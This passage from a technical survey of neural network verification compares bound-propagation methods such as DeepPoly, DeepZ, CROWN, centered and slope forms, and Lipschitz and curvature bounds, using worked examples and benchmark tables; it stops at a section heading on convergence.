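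The terms in x cancel, but the relaxation error does not. A Hansen-style expression, 0.5x + [0, 0.5], gives the same interval. ReluVal replaces y with [0, 1] and obtains [−1, 1]. A lower line with slope 0 does no better in a forward method, because subtracting 0.5x + 0.5 from 0 also gives a lower bound of −1.

Affine arithmetic gives exactly 0, because both copies of y contain the same noise symbol.

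In return, forward pairs are compact. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. At any depth, each neuron needs two expressions, each with five coefficients and a constant, for a total of 12 numbers. An affine form in the last hidden layer can need 256 numbers, because each of the 250 earlier ReLUs may have added a symbol.

### Back-substitution step by step

Back-substitution removes the error in y − y without using noise symbols. The verifier stores each neuron's bounds as linear functions of the previous layer's neurons, not of the network's inputs. To bound an output, it starts with the output's formula and works back towards the inputs. In y − y, the coefficient of y is 1 − 1 = 0, so y disappears before the verifier has to choose a bound for it.

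Three well-known verifiers work this way. Fast-Lin (Weng and colleagues, 2018) uses the same parallel lines as Neurify, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge Fast-Lin as concurrent work. Fast-Lin's successor, CROWN, handles general activation functions and lets the slope of a ReLU's lower bound vary. DeepPoly, published in 2019, uses nearly the same scheme. According to *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), it remains one of the most widely used verifiers based on abstract interpretation.

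For an upper bound, each step replaces every neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper linear bound, and every neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower one. For a lower bound, the choices are reversed. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes this sign rule as the core of DeepPoly's algorithm. The verifier repeats the step until only input variables remain, then takes the expression's largest or smallest value over the input region.

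The larger network that Singh and colleagues build around the running example shows the whole procedure. Let a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The next layer computes h1 = ReLU(a + b) and h2 = ReLU(a − b), and the first output is h1 + h2 + 1. To find an upper bound on this output, DeepPoly proceeds as follows:

1. Earlier passes have shown that a + b lies in [0, 3] and a − b in [−2, 2]. The first unit is therefore stable, with h1 = a + b, and the second satisfies h2 ≤ 0.5(a − b) + 1.
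2. Substituting these into h1 + h2 + 1 and collecting terms gives 1.5a + 0.5b + 2.
3. Both coefficients are positive, so the upper bounds a ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 and b ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 apply. Substituting them gives x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4.
4. The largest value of this expression over the box is 5.5.

The true maximum is 5, and interval arithmetic gives 7. A forward method with the same relaxations gives 6. The difference comes from b, which raises h1 and lowers h2. Back-substitution adds the two coefficients of b, 1 and −0.5, before bounding it, whereas the forward method has already used the upper bound of b in one place and the lower bound in the other.

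The same procedure proves the property that interval arithmetic could not, because h2 cancels in the difference between the two outputs. DeepPoly bounds this difference between 1 and 4.

Terms still cancel only if they refer to the same neuron, so back-substitution does not solve the problem of comparing two copies of a network.

The final evaluation over the input region has a closed form. Suppose the region contains every x within distance ε of a point x₀, measured in the p-norm, and the last expression is Ax + b. Its largest value is then

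Ax₀ + b + ε‖A‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For a box with equal sides, p is infinite and q is 1, so the last term is ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, as in an affine form. For a Euclidean ball, q is 2. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* uses this formula with back-substitution to verify networks that encode data for transmission.

### The cost of going backwards

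Relaxing a neuron requires the range [l, u] of its input, and computing that range accurately requires a separate back-substitution. DeepPoly therefore runs one for every hidden neuron, layer by layer from the first. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) identifies this step as the main bottleneck and moves it to GPUs.

For a fully connected network with L layers of n neurons, one back-substitution takes up to about n²L operations, and the whole analysis takes on the order of n³L². Affine forms require computation of the same order when every neuron is unstable, but much less when few are.

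The verifier can also stop early at any layer and get a sound bound by inserting the known numerical ranges of the remaining neurons. Singh and colleagues suggest this as a way to trade precision for speed. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* describes an algorithm that computes such a bound at each layer as it works backward through the network. Since every bound is sound, the verifier can keep the tightest. These extra bounds play the same role as the ordinary interval that INTLAB stores beside each affine form.

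### Why parallel lines give the same bounds as affine forms

In its original experiments, DeepZ proved exactly as many properties as Fast-Lin. Singh and colleagues remark in the DeepPoly paper that the two methods can be shown to be equally precise on feed-forward ReLU networks, but they omit the proof, which is short.

Let neuron j be an unstable ReLU with input z_j in [l_j, u_j]. Write λ_j = u_j/(u_j − l_j) and μ_j = −u_j·l_j/(2(u_j − l_j)). Fast-Lin uses

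λ_j·z_j ≤ ReLU(z_j) ≤ λ_j·z_j + 2μ_j,

and DeepZ uses

ReLU(z_j) = λ_j·z_j + μ_j + μ_j·ε_j.

Suppose that both methods have the same ranges [l_j, u_j]. During back-substitution for an upper bound, let A_j be the coefficient of neuron j's output. If A_j is positive, the upper line replaces the output and adds the constant 2A_j·μ_j. If A_j is negative, the lower line replaces it and adds nothing. A single expression covers both cases:

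A_j·λ_j·z_j + (A_j + |A_j|)·μ_j.

Because the lower and upper lines are parallel, the coefficient of z_j is A_j·λ_j whatever the sign of A_j, and the sign affects only the constant. The coefficients that reach earlier layers are therefore the same as in a network where each unstable ReLU multiplies its input by λ_j.

DeepZ's forward pass also multiplies z_j by λ_j. Later layers multiply the offset μ_j and the term μ_j·ε_j by the same weights and slopes that back-substitution uses, and the products of these along all paths to the output sum to A_j. The two terms therefore contribute A_j·μ_j + A_j·μ_j·ε_j, whose maximum is (A_j + |A_j|)·μ_j, the same constant as in back-substitution. The input terms also have the same coefficients in both methods, so the upper bounds agree. For lower bounds, both constants become (A_j − |A_j|)·μ_j.

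It remains to justify the assumption about the ranges. In the first layer there are no earlier ReLUs, so both methods compute the same exact ranges. If the ranges agree in all layers up to some depth, the slopes agree as well, and the argument above shows that the ranges in the next layer agree. By induction, they agree throughout the network. □

In the running example, each hidden unit has λ = 0.5, μ = 0.5 and A = 1. Back-substitution gives x1 ≤ o ≤ x1 + 2, so o lies in [−1, 3], the same interval that the zonotope gives.

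Jordan and colleagues prove a related result for a method Kolter and Wong derived from optimisation duality. At every layer, the bounds from this method equal the smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope. Three research groups thus arrived at the same numbers, starting respectively from program analysis, linear bounds and duality.

The equivalence holds only in exact arithmetic and only if both methods take their ranges from the linear expressions alone. It applies to the bounds, not the running time, and DeepZ was faster than Fast-Lin because it needs no backward pass. Once a zonotope reaches the output, the verifier can compute the difference between any two class scores directly, while back-substitution needs a new pass for each difference.

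### What a free lower slope changes

The proof depends on the lines being parallel, which back-substitution does not require. For any slope s between 0 and 1, the line s·z lies on or below ReLU(z), so it is a sound lower bound. The upper line is still the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u).

If both hidden units in the running example use the lower slope s, then o is at least s(x1 + x2) + s(x1 − x2) = 2s·x1, whose smallest value is −2s. The upper bound x1 + 2 does not depend on s.

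| Method | Bound on o, x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|
| True range | [0, 2] |
| ReluVal | [0, 4] |
| Parallel lines (DeepZ, Fast-Lin) | [−1, 3] |
| Lower slope 0 (DeepPoly) | [0, 3] |
| Lower slope 1 | [−2, 3] |

Slope 0 gives the same result as intersecting the zonotope with an interval, but in one calculation, and the improved lower bound stays part of the linear expressions. Even a linear program that uses the full triangle around each ReLU cannot lower the upper bound of 3, because at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 both units can output 1.5 within their triangles.

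DeepPoly and CROWN choose a lower slope of 0 or 1 separately for each neuron. DeepPoly chooses the slope that gives the smaller triangle, which is 0 if u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise. Keeping both lower lines would give tighter bounds, but each neuron would double the number of combinations. In the running example, two lower bounds for each hidden unit produce four for o, and a neuron with p positively weighted inputs could have 2^p.

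The area rule sets the slope for each neuron in isolation, but the best slope depends on what later layers compute from that neuron's output. For x in [−1, 1], slope 0 gives the best lower bound on ReLU(x) itself. ReLU(x) − x is never negative, and slope 1 proves this, while slope 0 gives a lower bound of only −1. ReLU(x) − 0.5x also has a minimum of 0, but only slope 0.5 gives that bound. DeepPoly's two candidate slopes, 0 and 1, both give −0.5, while DeepZ's parallel lines have slope 0.5 and give the exact bound.

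α-CROWN therefore treats the lower slopes as adjustable numbers. It computes a bound, uses gradients to find how the bound changes with each slope, adjusts the slopes, and repeats. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so the verifier can stop at any point and still have a valid proof. Different outputs can have different slopes. The price is many passes through the network instead of one.

### DeepPoly against DeepZ

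Singh and colleagues measured the benefit of DeepPoly's simple choice between 0 and 1 on the same kinds of image classifiers as in the DeepZ experiments.

| Network | Activation | Hidden units | ε | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | ReLU | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, fully connected | ReLU | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
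| MNIST, fully connected | Tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| MNIST, convolutional | ReLU | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| MNIST, convolutional | ReLU | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| MNIST, convolutional | ReLU | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | ReLU | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

DeepPoly's gains on fully connected ReLU networks are large. Tighter bounds in early layers leave fewer neurons unstable in later ones, which adds to the gains. DeepPoly was also faster on these networks, by up to 4 times on the 1,810-unit network.

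For sigmoid and tanh, the formulas suggest that DeepPoly's improvement over DeepZ comes from neurons whose input range lies entirely on one side of 0. The curve bends in only one direction there, so DeepPoly can use the chord as one bound and a tangent as the other, while DeepZ has to use the tangent's slope for both. If the range contains 0, DeepPoly uses exactly the two lines that bound DeepZ's band.

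DeepPoly's advantage is less clear on the large convolutional networks, which their developers had trained to be easy to verify. It took 3 to 10 times as long as DeepZ, and DeepZ proved slightly more at ε = 0.2. DeepZ also proved slightly more on a smaller network of this type for ε up to 0.10, although DeepPoly led by 70% to 53% at 0.12. Singh and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they say that DeepPoly is always more precise on their benchmarks. They attribute its longer running time to convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on only a few others, because zonotopes exploit this sparsity better.

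### What each design keeps

| Design | What it stores for each neuron | Bound on y − y | Bound on o | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | Two numbers | [−1, 1] | [0, 4] | About two evaluations |
| ReluVal | Two expressions in the inputs, or constants | [−1, 1] | [0, 4] | Grows with the number of inputs |
| Forward parallel lines | Two expressions in the inputs | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1, 3] | Grows with the number of inputs |
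| Affine forms (DeepZ) | One expression in the inputs and errors | 0 | [−1, 3] | Grows with the number of unstable neurons |
| Back-substitution, parallel lines | Two expressions in the previous layer | 0 | [−1, 3] | One backward pass per neuron |
| Back-substitution, lower slope 0 | Two expressions in the previous layer | 0 | [0, 3] | One backward pass per neuron |

Only back-substitution with a free slope does well in both tests. Affine forms preserve the cancellation but require parallel lower and upper bounds. Pairs of bounds propagated forward lose the cancellation, although they can have any slopes.

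### A comparison to read with caution

*Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) compared three of these designs on six publicly available digit classifiers. The results seem to contradict the analysis above. The table shows average output widths for two of the networks, neither of which was trained for robustness.

| Method | 4 layers of 1,024, ε = 0.02 | 4 layers of 1,024, ε = 0.1 | 6 layers of 500, ε = 0.02 | 6 layers of 500, ε = 0.1 |
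|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 1,088.51 | 5,385.14 | 35.15 | 315.58 |
| "Symbolic" | 1.20 | 4.85 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| "Affine" | 9.35 | 843.41 | 0.19 | 131.77 |
| Separate lower and upper functions | 123.84 | 2,260.3 | 2.83 | 101.89 |

The "symbolic" variant replaces an unstable ReLU with λz plus a new variable between 0 and −λl. The "affine" variant replaces it with λz − λl/2 plus a noise symbol with weight −λl/2. The noise symbol ranges from −1 to 1, so the last two terms add up to a value between 0 and −λl. Both variants therefore describe the same set and must give equal bounds in exact arithmetic, but the reported widths differ by a factor of 174 on the larger network and 321 on the deeper one.

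The relaxation cannot cause this gap, so the cause must be in the implementation. The "affine" variant includes extra terms for rounding errors, but ordinary rounding errors are so small that it would be surprising if they widened a four-layer network's output from about 5 to over 800. The paper also prints the midpoint of an interval [a, b] as (a − b)/2 instead of (a + b)/2, which may just be a misprint.

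The narrow results also need checking. When the input range became five times as wide, the "symbolic" width on the larger network grew only fourfold, whereas bounds of this kind usually grow faster than the input range because more neurons become unstable and each adds an error. Until someone reproduces the experiment, it is not evidence that symbolic expressions beat affine forms.

The third variant is a forward pair with lower slope 0. Its wide bounds on the larger network are consistent with the y − y example, where such a pair recovers none of the cancellation. Szász and Bánhelyi call affine forms well known, but the source they cite is an unrelated paper on affine structures on Lie groups.

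### Where the two families stand now

Linear bounds currently lead in competition, where the 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, a tool that grew out of CROWN. The α stands for the optimised slopes, and the β for a way to include the constraints that arise when the verifier splits a neuron into its two cases. Zonotope tools remain competitive, and one of them, PyRAT, came second in 2024. These rankings compare complete tools, including their splitting strategies, use of graphics processors and search for counterexamples, so they do not measure the quality of the bounds alone.

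Jordan and colleagues collected figures that give some idea of how much the other components matter. They compare CROWN's single pass; their own ZonoDual, which optimises bounds over zonotopes without splitting; and β-CROWN, which adds splitting to linear bounds. Each entry shows the share of images proved robust and the time taken.

| MNIST network | ε | CROWN | ZonoDual | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
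| Fully connected, 5 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 16.0% (1 s) | 28.5% (24 s) | 69.9% (102 s) |
| Fully connected, 8 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 25.9% (6 s) | 29.7% (26 s) | 73.5% (95 s) |
| Small convolutional | 0.12 | 15.8% (3 s) | 52.6% (38 s) | 72.7% (7 s) |

Optimisation over zonotopes proves more than a single pass of linear bounds on all three networks, and much more on the convolutional one. β-CROWN proves far more than either. Its bounds are quick to compute, which matters because splitting can require millions of them. Jordan and colleagues leave open whether a zonotope method with splitting could outperform β-CROWN.

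## Centered forms and the derivative of a network

A centered form treats the network as a single function, whereas affine forms and linear bounds approximate it one neuron at a time. It combines the exact output at a center point c with a bound on how far the output can move within the box. This bound is usually computed by bounding the network's derivative over the box.

### The mean-value form

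Suppose f has a derivative on an interval X that contains c. By the mean value theorem, every x in X satisfies f(x) = f(c) + f′(ξ)(x − c) for some point ξ between c and x. The position of ξ is unknown, but it lies in X. Any interval F′(X) that contains all values of the derivative on X therefore gives the sound enclosure

f(c) + F′(X)(X − c).

This is the mean-value form, an idea that goes back to Moore's work in the 1960s. For a function of several inputs, F′(X) holds one interval per partial derivative, and each multiplies the range of the corresponding input's distance from the centre. A program can compute F′(X) by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation, using intervals in place of numbers.

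The mean-value form bounds x(10 − x) on [4 − r, 4 + r] more tightly than plain intervals, which overestimate the width of the range by a factor of 5. The function's value at the centre is 24, and its derivative 10 − 2x lies in [2 − 2r, 2 + 2r], so the mean-value form is 24 ± (2r + 2r²), with width 4r + 4r². The true width is 4r for r up to 1, so the overestimation factor is 1 + r, which is 2 for r = 1 and 1.1 for r = 0.1. The mean-value form is tighter because the derivative already combines the opposing effects of x and 10 − x.

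On wide intervals, the mean-value form can give a looser bound than plain interval arithmetic. *An Optimized Interval Slope Arithmetic and its Application* (Ratz, 1996) evaluates x² − 4x + 2 on [1, 7], where the true range is [−2, 23]. Plain interval arithmetic gives [−25, 47], while the mean-value form with centre 4 gives [−28, 32], which has a tighter upper bound but a looser lower bound.

### Slopes instead of derivatives

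The derivative bound covers the rate of change between any two points of X, but the centered form needs only the rate of change between c and each other point. That rate is the slope (f(x) − f(c))/(x − c). If an interval S contains the slope for every x in X other than c, then f(c) + S(X − c) is sound too. *Twin Estimates for Slopes* (2002) credits Alefeld (1980) and Krawczyk and Neumaier (1985) with introducing the concept of slopes.

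In Ratz's example, f(x) − f(4) = x² − 4x, so the slope from c = 4 is (x² − 4x)/(x − 4) = x. The slope lies in [1, 7], whereas the derivative 2x − 4 lies in [−2, 10]. The slope form gives [−19, 23], whose upper bound is exact.

A program can compute slopes automatically, much as it computes derivatives. For each intermediate quantity u, it stores the range U over X, the value u(c) at the centre c, and a slope interval. For a sum, it adds the slope intervals. For a product uv, it adds v(c) times the slope of u to U times the slope of v. The first term covers moving u away from the centre while v stays at v(c), and the second covers then moving v while u can be anywhere in U. For x(10 − x) with centre 4, the slope interval is −X + 6 = [2 − r, 2 + r]. The slope form is then 24 ± (2r + r²), the same range that affine arithmetic gave.

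For a convex function, the slope from c never decreases as x increases, so its smallest and largest values occur at the ends of X. Rump's *Expansion and Estimation of the Range of Nonlinear Functions* (1996) uses this to compute slopes from endpoint values alone. It also adopts Hansen's (1968) idea of moving the inputs away from the centre one at a time, so that inputs not yet moved keep their centre values. On a two-variable test function by Broyden, both derivatives and ordinary slopes gave the range [−3.019, 3.947]. The one-at-a-time scheme, which also intersects alternative bounds, narrowed this to [−1.364, 1.364], and the endpoint rule narrowed it to [−0.761, 0.762]. The one-at-a-time scheme takes about twice the computation and storage of standard slopes.

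Even perfect slopes do not guarantee an exact range. Alefeld (1984), in *The Centered Form and the Mean Value Form*, proved that neither form can equal the true range if the function takes an extreme value inside the interval. This is because the term S(X − c) reaches its extremes at the ends of X, so if the function were largest inside the interval, the form would give a still larger value at one of the ends.

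### What replaces the derivative at a kink

ReLU has derivative 0 left of zero, 1 right of zero, and none at zero, so the mean value theorem fails for it. Between −1 and 2, ReLU rises from 0 to 2, an average rate of 2/3, but its derivative is never 2/3. A sound enclosure has to include the values between 0 and 1 as well.

Clarke's generalized gradient supplies them for functions whose rate of change is bounded. It is the smallest convex set containing all limits of the ordinary gradients, where they exist, at points approaching x. At zero this gives [−1, 1] for |x| and [0, 1] for ReLU. Kearfott's *Treating Non-Smooth Functions as Smooth Functions in Global Optimization* gives the same rule for the maximum of two quantities a and b, which is ReLU when b = 0. The derivative with respect to a is 1 if a is always larger, 0 if it is always smaller, and [0, 1] if the ranges overlap.

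Slopes need no derivative, and a slope interval can be narrower than the generalized gradient. Muñoz and Kearfott (2003) prove in *Slope Intervals, Generalized Gradients, Semigradients, Slant Derivatives, and Csets* that, for a function of one variable, the slope interval shrinks to a subset of the generalized gradient as X shrinks to c. They construct a zigzag function whose segments all have slope 1 or −1 and get shorter toward zero. Its generalized gradient at zero is [−1, 1], but the interval of its slopes from zero approaches [−1/3, 1/3]. For a ReLU at its kink, the two sets are the same.

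Even where the enclosures stay sound, the interval [0, 1] does not narrow as the box shrinks around a kink, which also affects the order of convergence discussed in the next section. Kearfott demonstrates the effect with the interval Newton method, which encloses a root by dividing the function's value at the centre by a slope interval. For |x² − x| − 2x + 2, which has both a root and a kink at 1, the method started from [0.7, 1.1] and proved on the third step that a root exists, but the width fell only to about a third at each step. By contrast, in the enclosures Rump prints in the 2005 chapter for the smooth function x² − 2, the number of correct digits roughly doubles at every step.

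### The interval Jacobian of a ReLU network

The matrix of all partial derivatives of a network is its Jacobian. At an input where no ReLU sits exactly at its kink, the chain rule gives

J = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} … D_1 W_1,

where W_1 to W_L are the weight matrices and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active ReLU and a 0 for every inactive one. Over a whole box, a ReLU whose input is never negative keeps the entry 1, one whose input is never positive keeps the entry 0, and an unstable one gets [0, 1].

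Justifying the use of this product in a centered form requires no theory of generalized gradients. As in differential zonotopes, the change in a ReLU's output between two network inputs x and c is s times the change in the ReLU's own input, for some s between 0 and 1. If the neuron is always active, s is 1, and if it is always inactive, s is 0. A weight layer multiplies the difference between its inputs by the weight matrix, since the biases cancel. Applying both steps layer by layer shows that f(x) − f(c) equals a product of the form above times x − c, with each diagonal entry in its allowed interval.

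ReluVal computes the interval Jacobian this way. Its forward pass records [0, 0], [1, 1] or [0, 1] for every ReLU. Its backward pass starts with the last layer's weights, multiplies them by the recorded intervals and then by the preceding weight matrix, and repeats these two steps until it reaches the inputs. Wang and colleagues use the resulting matrix to decide how to split the input box, not to bound the output, but it can be used for both.

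### The dependency problem moves into the derivative

For the running example, o = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), let d1 and d2 be the diagonal entries for the two units. The Jacobian is

(d1 + d2, d1 − d2).

On the shifted box, both units are always active, so d1 = d2 = 1 and the Jacobian is exactly (2, 0). The centre is (2.5, 0), where o = 5. The mean-value form is 5 + 2·[−0.5, 0.5] = [4, 6], the true range. Whenever every ReLU is stable, the network is affine on the box and its Jacobian is constant, so the form is exact apart from rounding.

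On the original box, both units are unstable and both entries lie in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds the Jacobian by ([0, 2], [−1, 1]). With centre (0, 0), where o = 0, the form gives

[0, 2]·[−1, 1] + [−1, 1]·[−1, 1] = [−3, 3].

This is wider than the plain interval bound, [0, 4]. The cause is again the dependency problem, now among the derivatives. Reaching 3 would require both d1 + d2 = 2 and d1 − d2 = 1, but the first equation holds only when d1 = d2 = 1, which makes the difference 0.

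Keeping the entries as symbols removes the contradiction. For fixed d1 and d2, the largest value over the box is |d1 + d2| + |d1 − d2|, which equals twice the larger entry and so is at most 2. The bound becomes [−2, 2]. No form with this centre can give a tighter bound, because its interval extends equally far above and below o(0, 0) = 0, so an interval that includes the true maximum of 2 must also include −2.

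Intersecting this bound with the plain interval bound [0, 4] gives [0, 2], the true range. Rump's 1996 scheme performs such an intersection at every operation. The result is exact here partly by luck, because o takes its minimum at the centre. Keeping all dependencies is also impractical for larger networks, since the obvious method checks all 2^k combinations of 0 and 1 for k unstable neurons.

### What slopes recover at an unstable neuron

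ReLU is convex, so Rump's endpoint rule applies to it despite the kink. Take a ReLU on X = [−2, 2] with centre c = −1, where its value is 0. The slope from −1 to −2 is 0, and the slope from −1 to 2 is 2/3, so all slopes lie in [0, 2/3]. Multiplying this interval by X − c = [−1, 3] bounds the output by [−2/3, 2]. Using the derivative interval [0, 1] instead gives the wider bound [−1, 3]. The true range is [0, 2].

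The bounds depend on the choice of centre. With centre 0, the slope and derivative forms both return [−2, 2]. With centre −2, the slopes lie in [0, 1/2], so the slope form gives the exact range, [0, 2], while the derivative form gives [0, 4].

Slopes help most with neurons that are barely unstable. Consider ReLU(x) − x, as in a network with a residual connection, for x in [−0.1, 2]. The ReLU is inactive on less than 5% of this range, but its derivative interval is still [0, 1]. Its slopes from the centre, 0.95, lie between about 0.905 and 1.

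| Method | Bound on ReLU(x) − x |
|---|---|
| True range | [0, 0.1] |
| Plain intervals | [−2, 2.1] |
| Mean-value form | [−1.05, 1.05] |
| Slope form | [−0.1, 0.1] |
| Affine form with DeepZ's line | [−0.095, 0.1] |

The derivative interval shows only that the neuron can switch, while the slope interval also depends on how much of the range lies on each side of the switching point.

Slopes can even exclude points that the triangle relaxation allows. For a ReLU on [−2, 2], the triangle contains the output 1.5 at input 1, but slopes between 0 and 2/3 from the centre −1 limit that output to at most 4/3. The slopes describe two wedges that meet at the centre point. This region is not convex, so it can fit the graph more closely than the triangle in places.

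In the running example with centre (−1, 0), both first-layer sums equal −1 at the centre and range over [−2, 2]. Each unit therefore has slopes s1 and s2 in [0, 2/3], and

o = s1(x1 + 1 + x2) + s2(x1 + 1 − x2).

Its extreme values over the allowed slopes and inputs are −2/3 and 8/3. The upper bound, about 2.67, improves on 3, the best bound available from the triangles. As before, computing it requires keeping s1 and s2 as symbols. If interval arithmetic first combines them into a slope for each input, the upper bound rises to 10/3. This loss grows with the number of layers. In Sharp and Jacobson's tests on neural surfaces, slope intervals had no advantage over affine arithmetic.

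### Lipschitz bounds

The simplest centered form in current use reduces the Jacobian to a single number, a Lipschitz constant L for the box. Between any two inputs in the box, the output changes by at most L times the distance between them. If every point of the box lies within distance ε of c, the output lies in f(c) ± Lε. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) call this the zeroth-order approximation in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* and note that it remains valid for ReLU networks.

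If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, L must bound the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. The interval Jacobian of the running example gives L = 2 + 1 = 3, but the smallest valid constant is 2. Sharp and Jacobson note that computing the smallest constant exactly is NP-hard for common network architectures, so practical methods compute upper bounds on it.

The oldest method multiplies the norms of the weight matrices. For this distance, the norm of a matrix is its largest absolute row sum, which is 2 for each of the two layers here, so L = 4. The product ignores all cancellation between layers. LipSDP instead solves a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem. Its bounds can be tight, but it takes too much computation for large networks.

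Sharifi and Fazlyab build on LipLT, which recovers some cancellation using only matrix products and norms. It splits each activation into a linear part dz and a remainder. If the activation's slopes lie between α and β, the remainder changes at a rate of at most m = max(|β − d|, |d − α|). With the same d for every neuron, a network with one hidden layer has the Lipschitz bound

L = m·‖W2‖·‖W1‖ + d·‖W2W1‖.

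Setting d = 0 gives the product of norms. For a ReLU, d = 1/2 leaves the remainder 0.5|z|, whose rate of change is 1/2. In the running example, W2W1 is (2, 0), because the two effects of x2 cancel in the linear part. The bound is 0.5·2·2 + 0.5·2 = 3, and no other d improves it. The decomposition resembles DeepZ's, which also uses slope 1/2 here and leaves an error term that cannot cancel.

Sharifi and Fazlyab's local version of LipLT uses the range of slopes each neuron can have within the given box. On the shifted box, every slope is 1, so setting d = 1 removes the remainder and leaves L = 2, the exact Lipschitz constant.

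### Curvature bounds for smooth activations

A Lipschitz bound discards the direction in which the network changes at the centre. For smooth activations such as tanh and sigmoid, Sharifi and Fazlyab retain it by using the exact gradient at c and bounding the curvature. The matrix of second derivatives is the Hessian. If the Hessian lies between two matrices N and M throughout the box, in the sense that its quadratic form lies between theirs, then every x in the box satisfies

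f(c) + ∇f(c)·(x − c) + ½(x − c)ᵀN(x − c) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(c) + ∇f(c)·(x − c) + ½(x − c)ᵀM(x − c).

Both bounds match the network's value and gradient at the centre, whereas CROWN's linear bounds need not match the gradient at any point. Some other verifiers use Taylor expansions too, but they expand each neuron separately and pass its error through the later layers. Sharifi and Fazlyab expand the whole network once and bound a single remainder, which they argue can reduce the local wrapping effect.

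In the one-neuron network tanh(x) − 0.4x, which has a direct connection from input to output, the changes in the two terms largely cancel as x varies over [0.9, 1.1].

| Method | Bound | Width |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0.3563, 0.3619] | 0.0056 |
| Plain intervals | [0.2763, 0.4405] | 0.1642 |
| Affine form with DeepZ's line | [0.3481, 0.3687] | 0.0205 |
| Mean-value form | [0.3529, 0.3703] | 0.0174 |
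| Slope form | [0.3563, 0.3669] | 0.0106 |
| Affine form with the Chebyshev line | [0.3563, 0.3637] | 0.0074 |
| Gradient at the centre plus curvature bounds | [0.3561, 0.3619] | 0.0058 |

The curvature form is only about 4% wider than the true range because the interval is narrow. Its error grows with the square of the distance from the centre, so the curvature term can dominate on wide boxes. Sharifi and Fazlyab therefore combine their bounds with splitting the input region.

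This method does not work for ReLU networks. Their Hessian is zero wherever it exists, but their gradient changes only at the kinks, where the Hessian does not exist, so substituting zero for the curvature would be unsound. In the running example, the gradient at (0.5, 0) is (2, 0), and a first-order expansion from there gives o = −2 at (−1, 0), where the output is 0.

### When the property itself concerns a derivative

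Derivatives are one of several ways to bound a network's outputs. Some properties, however, concern the derivatives themselves, and bounds on a function's values are not enough to determine whether those properties hold. For example, the function 0.01·sin(1000x) stays within [−0.01, 0.01], but its derivative reaches 10.

Numerical analysts had a related need to prove that an equation has exactly one solution in an interval. Rump's 2005 chapter describes the standard argument. To solve f(x) = 0, define g(x) = x − R·f(x) for a fixed non-zero number R. If g maps an interval X into itself, a solution exists in X. For f(x) = x² − 2, X = [1.3, 1.5] and R = 1/2.8, plain interval evaluation of g gives about [1.21, 1.61], which does not fit inside X. Plain evaluation can never give an interval that fits unless f is zero throughout X, because subtracting a range from X cannot make X narrower. The mean-value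 form with center 1.4 gives about [1.407, 1.421], which lies strictly inside X and proves that there is exactly one solution.

Control engineering supplies a current example for neural networks. A control barrier function B assigns a number to each state of a system, such as a robot, so that every state with B(x) ≥ 0 is safe. If the state changes at the rate p(x) + q(x)u, where u is the control input, B must satisfy

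∇B(x)·p(x) + max over u of ∇B(x)·q(x)u + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

wherever B(x) ≥ 0. Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the region, where B(x) = 0, the condition requires some control input that keeps B from decreasing, so the controller can always keep the system inside.

When B is a neural network, checking this condition requires bounds on its gradient. Earlier tools often used general-purpose logic solvers, which scale poorly with network size. Faster tools based on splitting handled only ReLU networks, whose gradients are easy to compute. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends linear bounds from the network's values to its gradient, for a broad range of activation functions.

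They start from the same product of weight matrices and activation derivatives as the interval Jacobian. But they enclose each activation's derivative between two linear functions of the neuron's input, not between two constants. Multiplying the layers then involves products of two uncertain quantities, which they replace with linear bounds known as McCormick relaxations. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

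ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀.

The upper ends of the two ranges give a second lower bound, and similar products give two upper bounds. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, and the same holds for the upper bounds, so the method can tune the weights.

For example, let a = x and b = 1 − x, with x in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds ab by [0, 1], although its true range is [0, 0.25]. The two McCormick upper bounds are x and 1 − x. Their average is 0.5 for every x, so ab is at most 0.5. This is half the interval upper bound because the relaxation keeps both factors as functions of x, which preserves the dependency between them.

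Vertovec and colleagues repeat this step from the last layer to the first to obtain linear functions of the network's input that bound every entry of the Jacobian from above and below. They combine these with linear bounds on B and on the system's dynamics to get a linear condition that implies the original barrier condition. In their experiments, the method verified larger networks than the leading solver-based techniques could.

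## Splitting the problem when one pass is too loose

When a single pass over the whole box gives a bound too loose to settle the property, the verifier can split the problem into pieces and bound each one separately. The property holds on the whole box if it holds on every piece. Branch and bound, the usual method, drops each piece once its bound proves the property and splits only the others further. The number of pieces it needs depends on how quickly the bounds tighten as the pieces shrink.

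### Second-order convergence for smooth functions

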